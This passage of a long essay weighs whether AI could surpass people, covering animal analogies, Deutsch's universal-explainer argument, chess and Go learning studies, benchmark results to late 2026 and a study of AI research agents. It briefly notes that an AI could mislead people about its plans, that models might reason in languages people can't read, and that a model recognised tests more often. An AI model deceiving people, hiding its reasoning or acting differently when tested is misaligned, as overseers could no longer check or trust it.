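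Whatever the motive, people make the decisions. A dog's owner decides whether it breeds, when it goes out, and when the vet should put it down. Farmers decide the same things for cattle. In much of the world, hatcheries that supply egg farms kill male chicks soon after they hatch, because males don't lay. Affection makes these decisions kinder on the whole, but the animal still makes none of them, and they aren't always good. People who love pugs have bred them with faces so flat that many struggle to breathe.

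Pets also get some protection from people other than their owners. Neighbours report cruelty, and courts punish it. If a single AI system outclassed everyone, people would have no similar protection from it unless other systems were powerful enough to restrain it or people had built in restraints beforehand.

The comparison with pets has another weakness. People are fond of dogs partly because they have bred them over thousands of years to be good company, so the stronger party shaped the weaker one to suit itself. With AI, the weaker party does the shaping, at least at first, so an AI's affection for people would have to come from how people had made it.

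### Differences that affect every comparison

Animals did not design humans. Edoardo Campanella writes in the Taipei Times that the gorillas' ancestors produced humans by pure chance, whereas a machine that outsmarts people will do so by design. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge held that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins. He may be right about the machine, but the comparison is poor evidence because rabbits and robins had no part in deciding what people want.

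The same difference is the main reason the comparisons can't show that a superior AI must be hostile. People treat animals as they do because of human appetites and sympathies, which an AI might not have. Its goals will depend on how people train it and how well the training works, and those goals could turn out kinder than ours or much stranger. For the same reason, people's affection for their pets is no evidence that AI will be fond of people.

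People can also talk with AI, whereas a gorilla can't ask people why they are cutting down the trees. Today's language models learn from human writing and so start with many human concepts, while people never started with any ant concepts. This weakens the case for expecting a mind that is wholly beyond comprehension, since an AI could choose to warn the householder about the refrigerant. But conversation also makes people vulnerable in a way that ants are not, because an AI that can explain a plan to people can also mislead them about it or persuade them to act against their own interests.

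Finally, people know in advance that AI may surpass them, whereas the gorillas' ancestors could not have foreseen humans, let alone prevented them. This gives people a chance to delay a system, restrict it or choose not to build it while they are still the stronger party. They can do so only if enough of them agree, and Campanella describes developers racing one another for market share. Foresight itself doesn't stop a gap in ability from becoming a gap in power, as happened with the gorillas.

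## Whether some things would be beyond human understanding

A good teacher could probably have taught the householder of 1517 how an air conditioner works. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are universal explainers, meaning they can come to understand anything that has an explanation. If he is right, a superintelligence might reach some ideas long before people do, but people could still come to understand all of them.

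### Deutsch's argument

The argument builds on a result that Alan Turing published in 1936. Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape, one at a time, by following a fixed table of rules. Depending on its table, a machine might add numbers or sort names. He proved that some tables make a machine universal, meaning that it can do whatever any other such machine does if that machine's rules are written on its tape. Ordinary computers are universal, apart from their limited memory. An old laptop could therefore run the same weather model as a new supercomputer, given enough storage and time.

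In *David Deutsch*, an interview by Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch applies this to the brain. His reasoning comes to four premises and a conclusion.

1. The human brain is a universal computer, so it can run any program that another computer can run.
2. The only limits that the brain's hardware sets are limits of speed and memory.
3. People can use technology to extend their speed and memory as far as any other being can.
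4. Understanding an explanation takes no further faculty that other minds could have and people could not.
5. Therefore, people can understand anything that any mind can understand.

Deutsch supports the premise about technology by arguing that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. To rule out a special faculty, he imagines someone born without the part of the brain that produces love or mathematical insight. That part affects the rest of the brain only through electrical and chemical signals, so a device that computed the same signals could replace it, and the person would then feel love or have the insight.

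### The case for permanent limits

Deutsch was answering the astronomer Martin Rees, among others. As Deutsch reports it, Rees's view is that people can understand quantum mechanics and apes can't, so there may be something beyond quantum mechanics that extraterrestrials understand and people never will, however much hardware they add to their brains.

The philosopher Colin McGinn gave the idea its usual name, cognitive closure, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A mind is closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can't lead it to understand that property or theory. McGinn thought that a rat's mind is closed to some things a monkey can grasp, and that a monkey's mind is closed to some things people can grasp. He proposed that human minds are closed to whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. People can observe their experiences by introspection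 and neurons by examining a brain, but neither method reveals both, so neither leads to a concept that connects them. He didn't think the connection was magical, and he allowed that a mind built differently might understand it easily.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, also used a rat as his example. He was speaking at the Starmus festival in Tenerife on 19 October 2026, a date given in El Cronista's *Geoffrey Hinton, padre de la IA y premio Nobel*. According to elDiarioAR's *Geoffrey Hinton*, he said that AI will understand things people never will, just as rats will never understand prime numbers. The linguist Noam Chomsky had long made a similar point about rats, which can learn many mazes but not one where the right turns come at the prime-numbered junctions. (In the same discussion, Hinton criticised Chomsky for not revising his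 views about language models.)

The rat example shows that a brain can be permanently unable to form a concept that other brains form easily. It is weaker evidence about people, because people can learn from definitions and rats can't. People have learned to think about negative numbers, infinities of different sizes and particles with no definite position, though none of these was useful to hunter-gatherers. But these successes don't show that people can understand everything, because a concept they couldn't form would not be among them. In an online discussion started by DragonGod, one commenter asks what a human would observe if a concept were beyond human understanding. They would probably just see a problem that stayed unsolved. Consciousness may be such a problem, but today we can't distinguish it from one that somebody will solve next century.

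In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy tries to prove that for some decisions of an advanced AI, no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible to people. His example is a system that weighs a hundred facts about a mortgage applicant. The applicant would learn nothing useful from a list of all hundred facts and their weights, but an explanation that named only the top two would be inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and might have changed the result.

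Yampolskiy then treats explaining a decision as compressing it without loss, so that the original can be recovered exactly. There are 2^N strings of N binary digits and only 2^N − 1 shorter strings, so no lossless method can shorten every string, and none can shorten more than about one in 500 by ten digits or more. The counting is correct, but it covers all possible strings, most of which have no pattern. A neural network can handle new cases only because it has found patterns in its training data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that such networks learn. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and argue that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how networks compute their answers, cannot succeed unless the principle is true. They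 don't prove it, and they point out that compression isn't enough for understanding, since a zip file is no easier to understand than the original.

Complete accuracy is also too high a standard. A doctor who tells a patient that an infection caused her fever leaves out nearly everything that happened in her body, but the patient still understands why she is ill. By Yampolskiy's standard, people don't understand one another either. He half concedes this when he notes that most people can't explain how they recognise faces. He also argues that because a human mind has finitely many states, it can never fully understand a mind with many more. But engineers understand how laptops work, even though a laptop has far more possible states than anyone could list. His arguments do make it likely that people will often have to settle for partial explanations, and the mortgage applicant's case shows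 that the missing part can matter.

### Problems with the premises

No brain is strictly a universal computer, because a universal computer needs unlimited memory. A notebook adds memory, but it doesn't let anyone hold more in mind at once. People get around this limit by grouping things together. A chess master sees a king, a rook and three pawns as one familiar arrangement, which leaves room to think about the rest of the board. Nobody knows whether every idea can be broken into groups small enough for human working memory.

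Very simple systems can also be universal, including Turing's paper-tape machine and the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules. Neither understands anything, so understanding must depend on the program as well as the hardware. Deutsch accepts this. He told Patel that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could give it a fully human intellect, and he guessed that its smaller memory would be enough. On his view, then, the ape has adequate hardware for quantum mechanics but lacks the program. People might likewise lack some further program, and having universal hardware doesn't rule this out.

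Deutsch replies that the ability to create explanations is all or nothing, so no program could be a step above the human one. DragonGod thinks the same about learning, and writes that after the jump to universality "there's nowhere higher to jump to". That may be true, but it restates the premise that no further faculty exists. The example of the missing brain part doesn't support it either, because the person in it lacked a faculty until someone installed it.

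The ape also shows how much Deutsch packs into the word "can". An ape with rearranged neurons might understand quantum mechanics, but nobody would normally say that apes can understand it. If people could grasp an AI's idea only after similar changes to their own brains, then people as they are now could not grasp it. (Whether they should merge with machines to keep up is a separate question.)

Tools that don't change the brain raise another problem, because running a computation is not the same as understanding it. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle, arguing against the claim that computers understand, imagined a man in a room who answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook. His answers are perfect, but he doesn't know any Chinese. A common reply is that the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese, even though the man doesn't. Even if this reply is right, it doesn't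 help Deutsch, because the man himself still doesn't understand.

If a mathematician and an AI produce a proof together, it makes sense to ask which of them understands it. We could test whether she can explain the idea to a student, apply it to a new case and notice when the AI has got it wrong. This would be fairer than taking away her computer, since she may need pencil and paper to multiply large numbers and still understand multiplication. If she passes, the tool has helped her to understand. If she can only report the output, she doesn't understand the proof, though the AI may.

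### People who cannot read a form

Patel put a harder case to Deutsch, that of the 21 to 24 per cent of Americans who scored at the lowest level of the National Adult Literacy Survey. He described them as unable to find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether the theory of universal explainers would fail if they couldn't explain quantum computing.

Deutsch granted that brain damage can leave someone unable to learn such things. But if the figure is 24 per cent of the population, he said, the cause is "definitely not hardware" and must be software, meaning the ideas and habits that people have acquired. He compared the people in this group to Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. Some of Deutsch's relatives quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak when they had to migrate. When Patel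 asked whether people who can't read the form could come to understand quantum computing, Deutsch said yes, though they might first have to learn a good deal of an unfamiliar culture.

The survey is weaker evidence against Deutsch than it sounds. According to its report, about a quarter of the people at the lowest level were immigrants who may still have been learning English, and about a third were 65 or older. Patel's better evidence was studies of identical twins raised in different families. He said the twins' IQ scores correlate at 0.8. Deutsch suggested that some unknown trait might lead different families to treat both twins alike, which is possible, but nobody has found such a trait.

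A more basic difficulty is that Deutsch can blame any failure to learn on a lack of motivation or preparation, unless the person has brain damage. Some students badly want to pass calculus, get years of patient help, and still fail. They may have had the wrong teachers, but at some point that explanation stops being convincing. One of DragonGod's commenters asks whether universality is supposed to begin at an IQ of 70, 80 or 90. There should be an answer if universality is all or nothing, but if it comes in degrees, some mind might have more of it than the most intelligent person does.

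### A proof too long to read

In the 1980s the mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could determine whether it is possible to colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple is all one colour. A Pythagorean triple is a set of three positive whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, that satisfy a² + b² = c². Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved in 2016 that it isn't possible. Such a colouring exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but not once 7,825 is included. There are about 3.6 × 10^2355 ways to colour 7,825 numbers, far too many to try one by one. The three divided the problem into about a million cases, which a supercomputer worked through in two days, and the resulting proof took up 200 terabytes.

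Someone who reads 250 words a minute takes in about 25 characters a second. If each byte is one character, the proof has 2 × 10^14 characters and would take her about 250,000 years to read without a break. A compressed version of 68 gigabytes would take 86 years. If all eight billion people on Earth divided the full proof among themselves, they could read it in about 17 minutes, but none of them would understand any better why the colouring fails at 7,825.

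Every step in the proof is elementary logic, and a schoolchild can understand the question, so the proof is out of reach only because of its length. A mind a million times as fast as a human one could read it in three months. It is unclear whether that mind would then know why the colouring fails. There may be no reason beyond the million cases, in which event the mind would have checked more than people can without gaining a concept they lack. Or there may be a short argument that nobody has found, which the mind could explain to people. Cognitive closure would require an argument that depends on a concept people cannot form, and nothing about this problem suggests one.

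More recent mathematics may provide a better test. According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in November that he had completed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. If the proof holds up, the test will be whether mathematicians can teach its ideas to their students or can only confirm that each line follows from the last.

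### What people have learned from stronger players

Chess and Go offer direct evidence, because machines have outplayed people at both for years. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach chess grandmasters ideas extracted from AlphaZero, a system that learned the game by playing against itself. They represented each concept as a direction in the network's internal activity that separates AlphaZero's chosen line of play from worse lines in its search. To find that direction, they took the vector v with the smallest sum of absolute values such that v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activations along the chosen line and a worse one. They kept only concepts they could teach to an earlier version of the network that lacked them, and they dropped any that human games could account for equally well.

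The four grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each tried four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The counts in the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, add up to 13 correct out of 52 before they studied the solutions and 24 out of 51 afterward. All four improved, with the largest individual gain from none of 12 to five of 12 and the smallest from six of 16 to seven of 15. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

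In one puzzle, White moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance that looks harmless. The advance weakens Black's king, which lets White give up the queen several moves later for a lasting advantage. The grandmaster had chosen a more natural bishop move, but understood the idea after studying AlphaZero's analysis and then solved two of the four new puzzles on that concept. On another concept, which favours space over material, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before studying its analysis but missed its move in a new puzzle afterwards.

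This gives Deutsch's view some support, but the study had only four participants and no comparison group, and it counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. The lesson may also have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general. The selection for teachability removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts. Many of those were probably familiar or applied to only one position, but the study didn't test whether people could have learned the rest. AlphaZero's chess is easier to learn from because it is partly like human chess. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many human chess concepts emerged in the network during training, which used no human games.

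The evidence from Go covers far more people. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves from the first 60 moves of professional games played between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate how much each move lowered the player's chance of winning compared with KataGo's own choice. The quality of play barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of similar programs in 2017. Ordinary moves improved by about 0.6 percentage points of winning chance. Novel moves, meaning the first move in each game to create a sequence that nobody had played before, improved by about 1.1 points, which reduced the gap between them and other moves from 0.6 points to 0.1.

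Professionals could have got these results by memorising the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues looked at moves that memory could not explain. The roughly 60 per cent of human moves that differed from KataGo's choice also improved. So did replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's line, and moves 21 to 50, by which point 99 per cent of games no longer match any earlier game. This is good evidence that the players learned something general. The evidence that the programs caused the improvement is weaker, because no group of professionals went without them, though the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence.

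A more recent experiment did have a comparison group. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries in Human Populations* (2025), Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues paid 1,155 people to collect points by moving through a network of links. The best strategy was to accept losses early in order to reach links worth 400 points each. The players formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players, and those in later generations could learn by watching a player from the previous one. In half the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were machines.

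Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the strategy. In nine of the 15 mixed populations, people learned it from the machines and passed it on to the last generation, long after the machines had gone, but in the other six it died out. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the later players in mixed populations could also explain the strategy in words, so many were not just copying moves. People can therefore easily learn something they would almost never have discovered themselves, at least when it can be stated in a sentence.

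Not every machine discovery improves human understanding. Brinkmann and colleagues contrast Go with AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein shapes have not yet given biologists new intuitions about how proteins fold. Better explanations might help. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that models can now explain their actions in English, which AlphaZero could not, but such explanations can still be incomplete or wrong.

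### Never, or not in time

The commenters in DragonGod's discussion disagree about whether an AI could have a thought that no human could understand in a billion years. One of them says he doesn't know, and that the answer makes no difference to the risks from AI or to anything else practical. He is right about most of the risks. If a regulator has thirty days to approve an AI's plan for a power grid, and following the reasoning would take her two hundred years, it makes no difference to her decision that she could understand the plan given enough time.

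Speed alone could put people in this position. If an AI reasoned at 1,000 times human speed, someone who did nothing but read its reasoning could follow only a thousandth of it, even if each step were clear. Hinton fears that the steps won't stay clear. ABC Color reported that, the day after his remark about rats, he warned that AI systems may switch to more efficient languages that people can't understand, and said he doubted much time was left to intervene "while we understand them".

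The distinction matters for what people could do about it. If they lack only time, they can slow the system down, divide the reading among many experts, or insist on plans with shorter explanations. The Go professionals had years to study the new programs, and it helped. None of this would help people understand an idea they could not form at all, though they might still be able to check its results, as one can test a medicine without knowing how it works.

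## Whether AI could be better than people at everything

An AI with ideas that no person could form might still be worse than people at something else, such as folding shirts. "Better than people" can mean better on average, better at most things, or better at each thing. Suppose a person scores 50 on each of five tasks. An AI that scores 100 on one task and 40 on the other four has a higher average, 52, but the person beats it at four tasks. An AI that scores 55 on four tasks and 0 on the fifth is better at most of them but has a lower average, 44. Only an AI that beats the person at all five tasks is better in all three senses.

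Bostrom's 2014 definition is close to the claim that AI could be better than people at most things, but it adds that the margin would be large. The claim that AI could be better than people at everything is refuted by a single counterexample. That counterexample may not matter much, since a firm that wants its accounts done doesn't care whether the software can fold shirts. But people would keep some leverage if AI systems needed the one thing that people still did better and had no substitute for it.

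### The objection that intelligence has many dimensions

In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of WIRED magazine, argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence is not a single quantity. He complains that Bostrom and others draw it as a line, much as Yudkowsky did in his diagram of the mouse and Einstein. Nobody knows how to order a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus on such a line. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person can do, but it is much worse than people at most other things. Kelly expects AI to bring many new kinds of mind that are different from ours but not superior.

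He is right about overall scores, such as the ones companies use to rank AI models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in November 2026 with a score of 65. The index combines results from separate tests into one number, and weighting the tests differently could put a different model first.

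The choice of weights doesn't matter, though, if an AI is better than a person at every ability, because its weighted total is higher with any positive weights. Abilities such as memory and spatial reasoning don't need a common unit either, since it is enough to know who is better at each. For example, people can tell without a scale of intelligence that a ten-year-old reads, counts, argues and plans better than a two-year-old.

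If the person is ahead at even one ability, the ranking again depends on how the abilities are weighted. Kelly's objection therefore weakens the claim that an AI could be better on average. It also weakens the claim that an AI could be better at most things, because cooking could count as one ability or as two hundred. But it doesn't show that an AI couldn't be better at every ability.

Kelly separately argues from engineering that no single entity will be better than people at everything they do. Designers can't optimise every dimension at once, he says, so a mind that does everything will do each thing less well than a specialist. Two centuries after the industrial revolution, machines as a class can outrun and outlift people, but no single machine beats an average person at everything physical, and he expects the same of AI.

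Trade-offs of this kind limit the best possible designs, but people are probably not one of those designs. A modern family car is faster, safer and quieter than a Ford Model T, although its designers had to trade some of those qualities against others. An AI could likewise lose to every specialist machine and still beat people. It could also use the specialists, for instance by passing a chess position to Stockfish, and a person competing with it would be no better off because Stockfish had chosen the move. The car does support Kelly in one respect, because it shows that a design can be better in nearly every way and still be worse in some. A farmer with a few hand tools could mend a Model T, and few owners could do that with a modern car.

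### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel expect people to keep leads of this sort. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), they define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Because the possible goals and environments are vast in number and there is no correct way to weigh them, a system might get very different scores on two models of general intelligence that are about equally plausible. They call an intelligence familiar to the degree that it resembles ours. They consider AI strange because it combines superhuman ability in some areas with failures in others, and because even within one area it can mix insight with mistakes that few people would make.

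Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the example of programs that label photographs. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no change, yet the program mislabels it. Critics took this as proof that the programs had never learned what the objects were. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer the explanation of Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that the programs respond consistently to features of the image that people can't see. People misperceive images too, as when an optical illusion makes two equal lines look unequal, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence.

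Puzzles show a similar mismatch. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, describes a 2024 study in which 316 people attempted 400 visual puzzles. How hard people found a puzzle did not predict how hard it was for AI systems. The systems have improved a great deal since then, but because of this finding, it isn't safe to assume that a machine that solves hard problems will also solve the ones people find easy.

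Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that people will probably keep outperforming machines at some things as long as the two have different architectures. The difference alone doesn't establish this. An AI that scores 95, 60 and 80 on three tasks has a different pattern of strengths from a person who scores 50, 55 and 40, but it still does better on all three. People will keep a lead only if the AI stays below the human level on at least one task.

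Their case is stronger if it rests on the number of abilities. Suppose there are 500, and an AI has a 99 per cent chance of overtaking people at each, independently of the rest. The chance that it overtakes them at all 500 is 0.99^500, which is less than 1 per cent. Real abilities aren't independent, because better vision helps with driving, surgery and sorting laundry. Developers also look for weaknesses and train them away. Some human leads still seem likely to last a long time, but many of them will probably be small and odd. Being better at telling a doctored photograph of a strawberry from one of a toy poodle is a real cognitive advantage, but it isn't much of a reason to need people.

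### What might stay human

Some people who say that machines will never replace us point out that each of us knows what we want. A diner, for example, knows better than the cook whether the soup is too salty for her. Her advantage comes from experiencing how the soup tastes to her, not from thinking better than the cook. Every other person is in the cook's position too, so this isn't an ability at which people in general surpass machines.

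Her advantage is also narrower than it seems. She knows how the soup tastes now, but an AI with a record of her meals might predict better than she could which of two dishes she will finish next week. People often mispredict what they will want to eat, as when they shop for food while hungry. On larger questions, such as whether to have a child, there may be nothing to know until she makes up her mind. In that case, she has the right to decide, which is not a cognitive ability, and she would keep it even if an AI could predict her decision every time.

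Bodily skill is more plausibly cognitive. Chilson and Schwitzgebel count grasping with five fingers among the things that require intelligence, along with seeing and following speech. We could find out how much of our advantage lies in the brain by giving a robot a hand with as many joints as ours and equally sensitive skin. If the robot still broke the eggs, that would suggest people are better at controlling a hand, whereas if it didn't, our advantage would have been only in the hand itself.

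Robots are improving at this. PYMNTS reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5, a Google DeepMind model, sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz lines with a 96 per cent success rate. That is still one failure in 25, and sorting parts is only a small fraction of what hands do. Kelly thinks bodies matter to thinking as well as to manual work. He argues that people think with their whole nervous system, including the part in the gut, and that only something like human tissue could think very much as humans do. He may be right, but a machine doesn't have to think as humans do to tie a shoelace well.

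Some work is valuable because a person did it. A factory could copy a grandmother's scarf exactly, and her grandson would still want the one she knitted. Chess fans still watch people play, although engines have been far stronger for years. This kind of value would remain even if AI were better than people at everything, but it is not a cognitive advantage. It depends on somebody caring who did the work, which an AI might not.

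A few cases are mixed. A man whose wife has died may want to talk to another widower, who knows from experience what the first year is like. An AI could know this only second-hand. It might still give him better advice, having learned from thousands of widowers, but he might prefer the company of someone who had been through it.

### Results up to November 2026

Confident predictions about what machines won't be able to do have often quickly proved wrong. The ARC Prize Foundation makes tests meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. Before it launched the newest, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026, it expected that an AI that solved the test's games might still need many more moves than a person. By September, a model needed fewer moves than a person.

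ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, with answers that a computer can check. Tier 4 contains the hardest problems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a task can be before a model fails half the time, and calls this the model's time horizon. The length of a task is the time it takes a skilled person.

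| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6%, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 0.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 62.7%, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness | None at launch | 99.9%, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
| METR's 50% time horizon | 3 hours 34 minutes, GPT-5 (August 2025) | At least 16 hours, Claude Mythos Preview (March 2026) |

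QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports the FrontierMath figures and adds that Astra later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, after which Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two percentages come from different sets of problems, 50 at launch and 43 after June 2026, when Epoch addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Even if 42 per cent of the original answers had been wrong, a perfect solver would still have scored about 58 per cent, so the errors can't explain most of the rise.

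The ARC Prize Foundation claims that humans can solve 100 per cent of the ARC-AGI-3 games. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them had solved completely. So some people can solve each game, but a typical person would not solve them all.

The scores depend on how many moves the AI takes as well as whether it completes each level. If the median successful player needs h moves for a level and the AI needs a moves, the AI scores (h/a)² for that level, up to a cap. An AI that takes twice as many moves as that player scores 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. So Astra's score of 62.7 per cent doesn't mean that it failed to solve the other 37.3 per cent of the games.

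The gap between 62.7 and 99.9 comes from the harness, the software that shows the model the game and passes on its moves. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none, 34 points more than its best result without the adapter. OpenAI had found the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six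 levels with its reasoning retained and its history condensed.

The Standard harness is the right one for comparing models with each other. TNW notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on that harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's own Standard score, 62.7 per cent. The adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because people remember their reasoning from one move to the next. With the adapter and at maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels.

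People were still cheaper than the AI. ARC Prize paid its participants roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, while the 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. This advantage is unlikely to last, because the price of running a given model usually falls.

METR's time horizons also bear on Kelly's doubt that the performance of AI was doubling at regular intervals. When he asked AI experts for evidence of this in 2017, they had no measure that could show it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, though later estimates by other organisations are nearer to four months, and METR has since cut some recent horizons by up to a fifth. METR also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so Claude Mythos Preview's real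 horizon could be considerably longer than the 16 hours in the table.

A long horizon doesn't make a model dependable, because it refers to tasks that the model fails half the time. Newer models are still inconsistent on shorter work. In *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026), OpenAI reports testing GPT-6.2 Astra, its November model, on questions about real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spends on medical transport. The model answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard and each attempt independent, it would answer about 91 per cent correctly on a single attempt. Without a figure for human analysts, we can't tell whether people would be more consistent.

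### Research questions without an answer key

FrontierMath problems have correct answers and ARC-AGI-3 games have a winning state, but much of research has neither. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which are models that work on a computer by themselves, on two questions whose answers had not yet been published. Each was the central question of an unpublished paper submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other asked how to detect a change in the character of the data reaching a certain kind of model. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, a $3,000 budget for its own reasoning, processors for experiments and web access. One of the original paper's authors then graded the agent's paper as if for a conference.

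The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues had to fix one bug in the software that ran the agents, but the agents got past every other technical obstacle themselves. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck in an endless loop of errors. The graders nonetheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

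Poor judgement accounts for most of the failure. In the study of personas, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other study, the agent tried several signals that might detect a change in the data, found that none worked well, and argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agents also had a separate copy of the model review their drafts, and in fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. They added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have started again. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

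GPT-5.6 Sol, which repeated the second question, made nearly the opposite mistake with its money. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days. Most of the money was gone before it had begun a large test of any idea, and only a few hundred dollars were left for writing. Its paper made no new contribution either.

The study used only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The graders had already answered the questions their own way in studies that took months, and no human team attempted them in six days. Kirgis and colleagues reply that more time would not have helped the agents, because they left so much of their budget unused. This is convincing about the agents, but we still don't know what score a person would have earned in a week. The team discloses that some of its core members are known for doubting that runaway superintelligence is near.

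The age of the models may matter more than any of this. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 under the Standard harness, so its rejected paper doesn't show that a model can master the games and still fail at research. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi), a review of OpenAI's safety report, quotes the company as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first publicly released model to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Nobody can say whether Astra would choose its research directions better until someone repeats the experiment with it. But in mid-2026, people still seem to have been better at recognising that an approach had failed and starting again, a far more important cognitive advantage than spotting doctored strawberries.

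### What a score shows about an ability

Language models can already beat the human average on IQ tests. In people, a high score may go together with a wider set of abilities, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that this gives no reason to expect the same abilities in a machine. For example, people who can park and change lanes can nearly always also recognise a child running after a ball, so a driving examiner can infer more about a learner than he sees during the test. A machine that passed the same test might not recognise the child. Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply the same reasoning to failures, so one bizarre mistake doesn't show that a system lacks broad ability.

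Practice can also inflate a score. *ARC-AGI-3* gives an example from the foundation's earlier puzzles, in which digits stand for colours. Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although its instructions did not include the colour key. Its training data had evidently included a lot of material about these puzzles. To reduce the problem, the foundation keeps the games used for official ARC-AGI-3 scores private and makes them unlike the public ones.

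Private games don't help if a model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, according to OpenAI's safety report, as quoted by thezvi.

Astra's result on the private games is still good evidence that it can work out unfamiliar rules quickly, and it refutes the view that only people can. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. A score is most informative about tasks that resemble the test, and researchers have to try other tasks to find out how well it predicts performance on them.

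### Forecasts and their definitions

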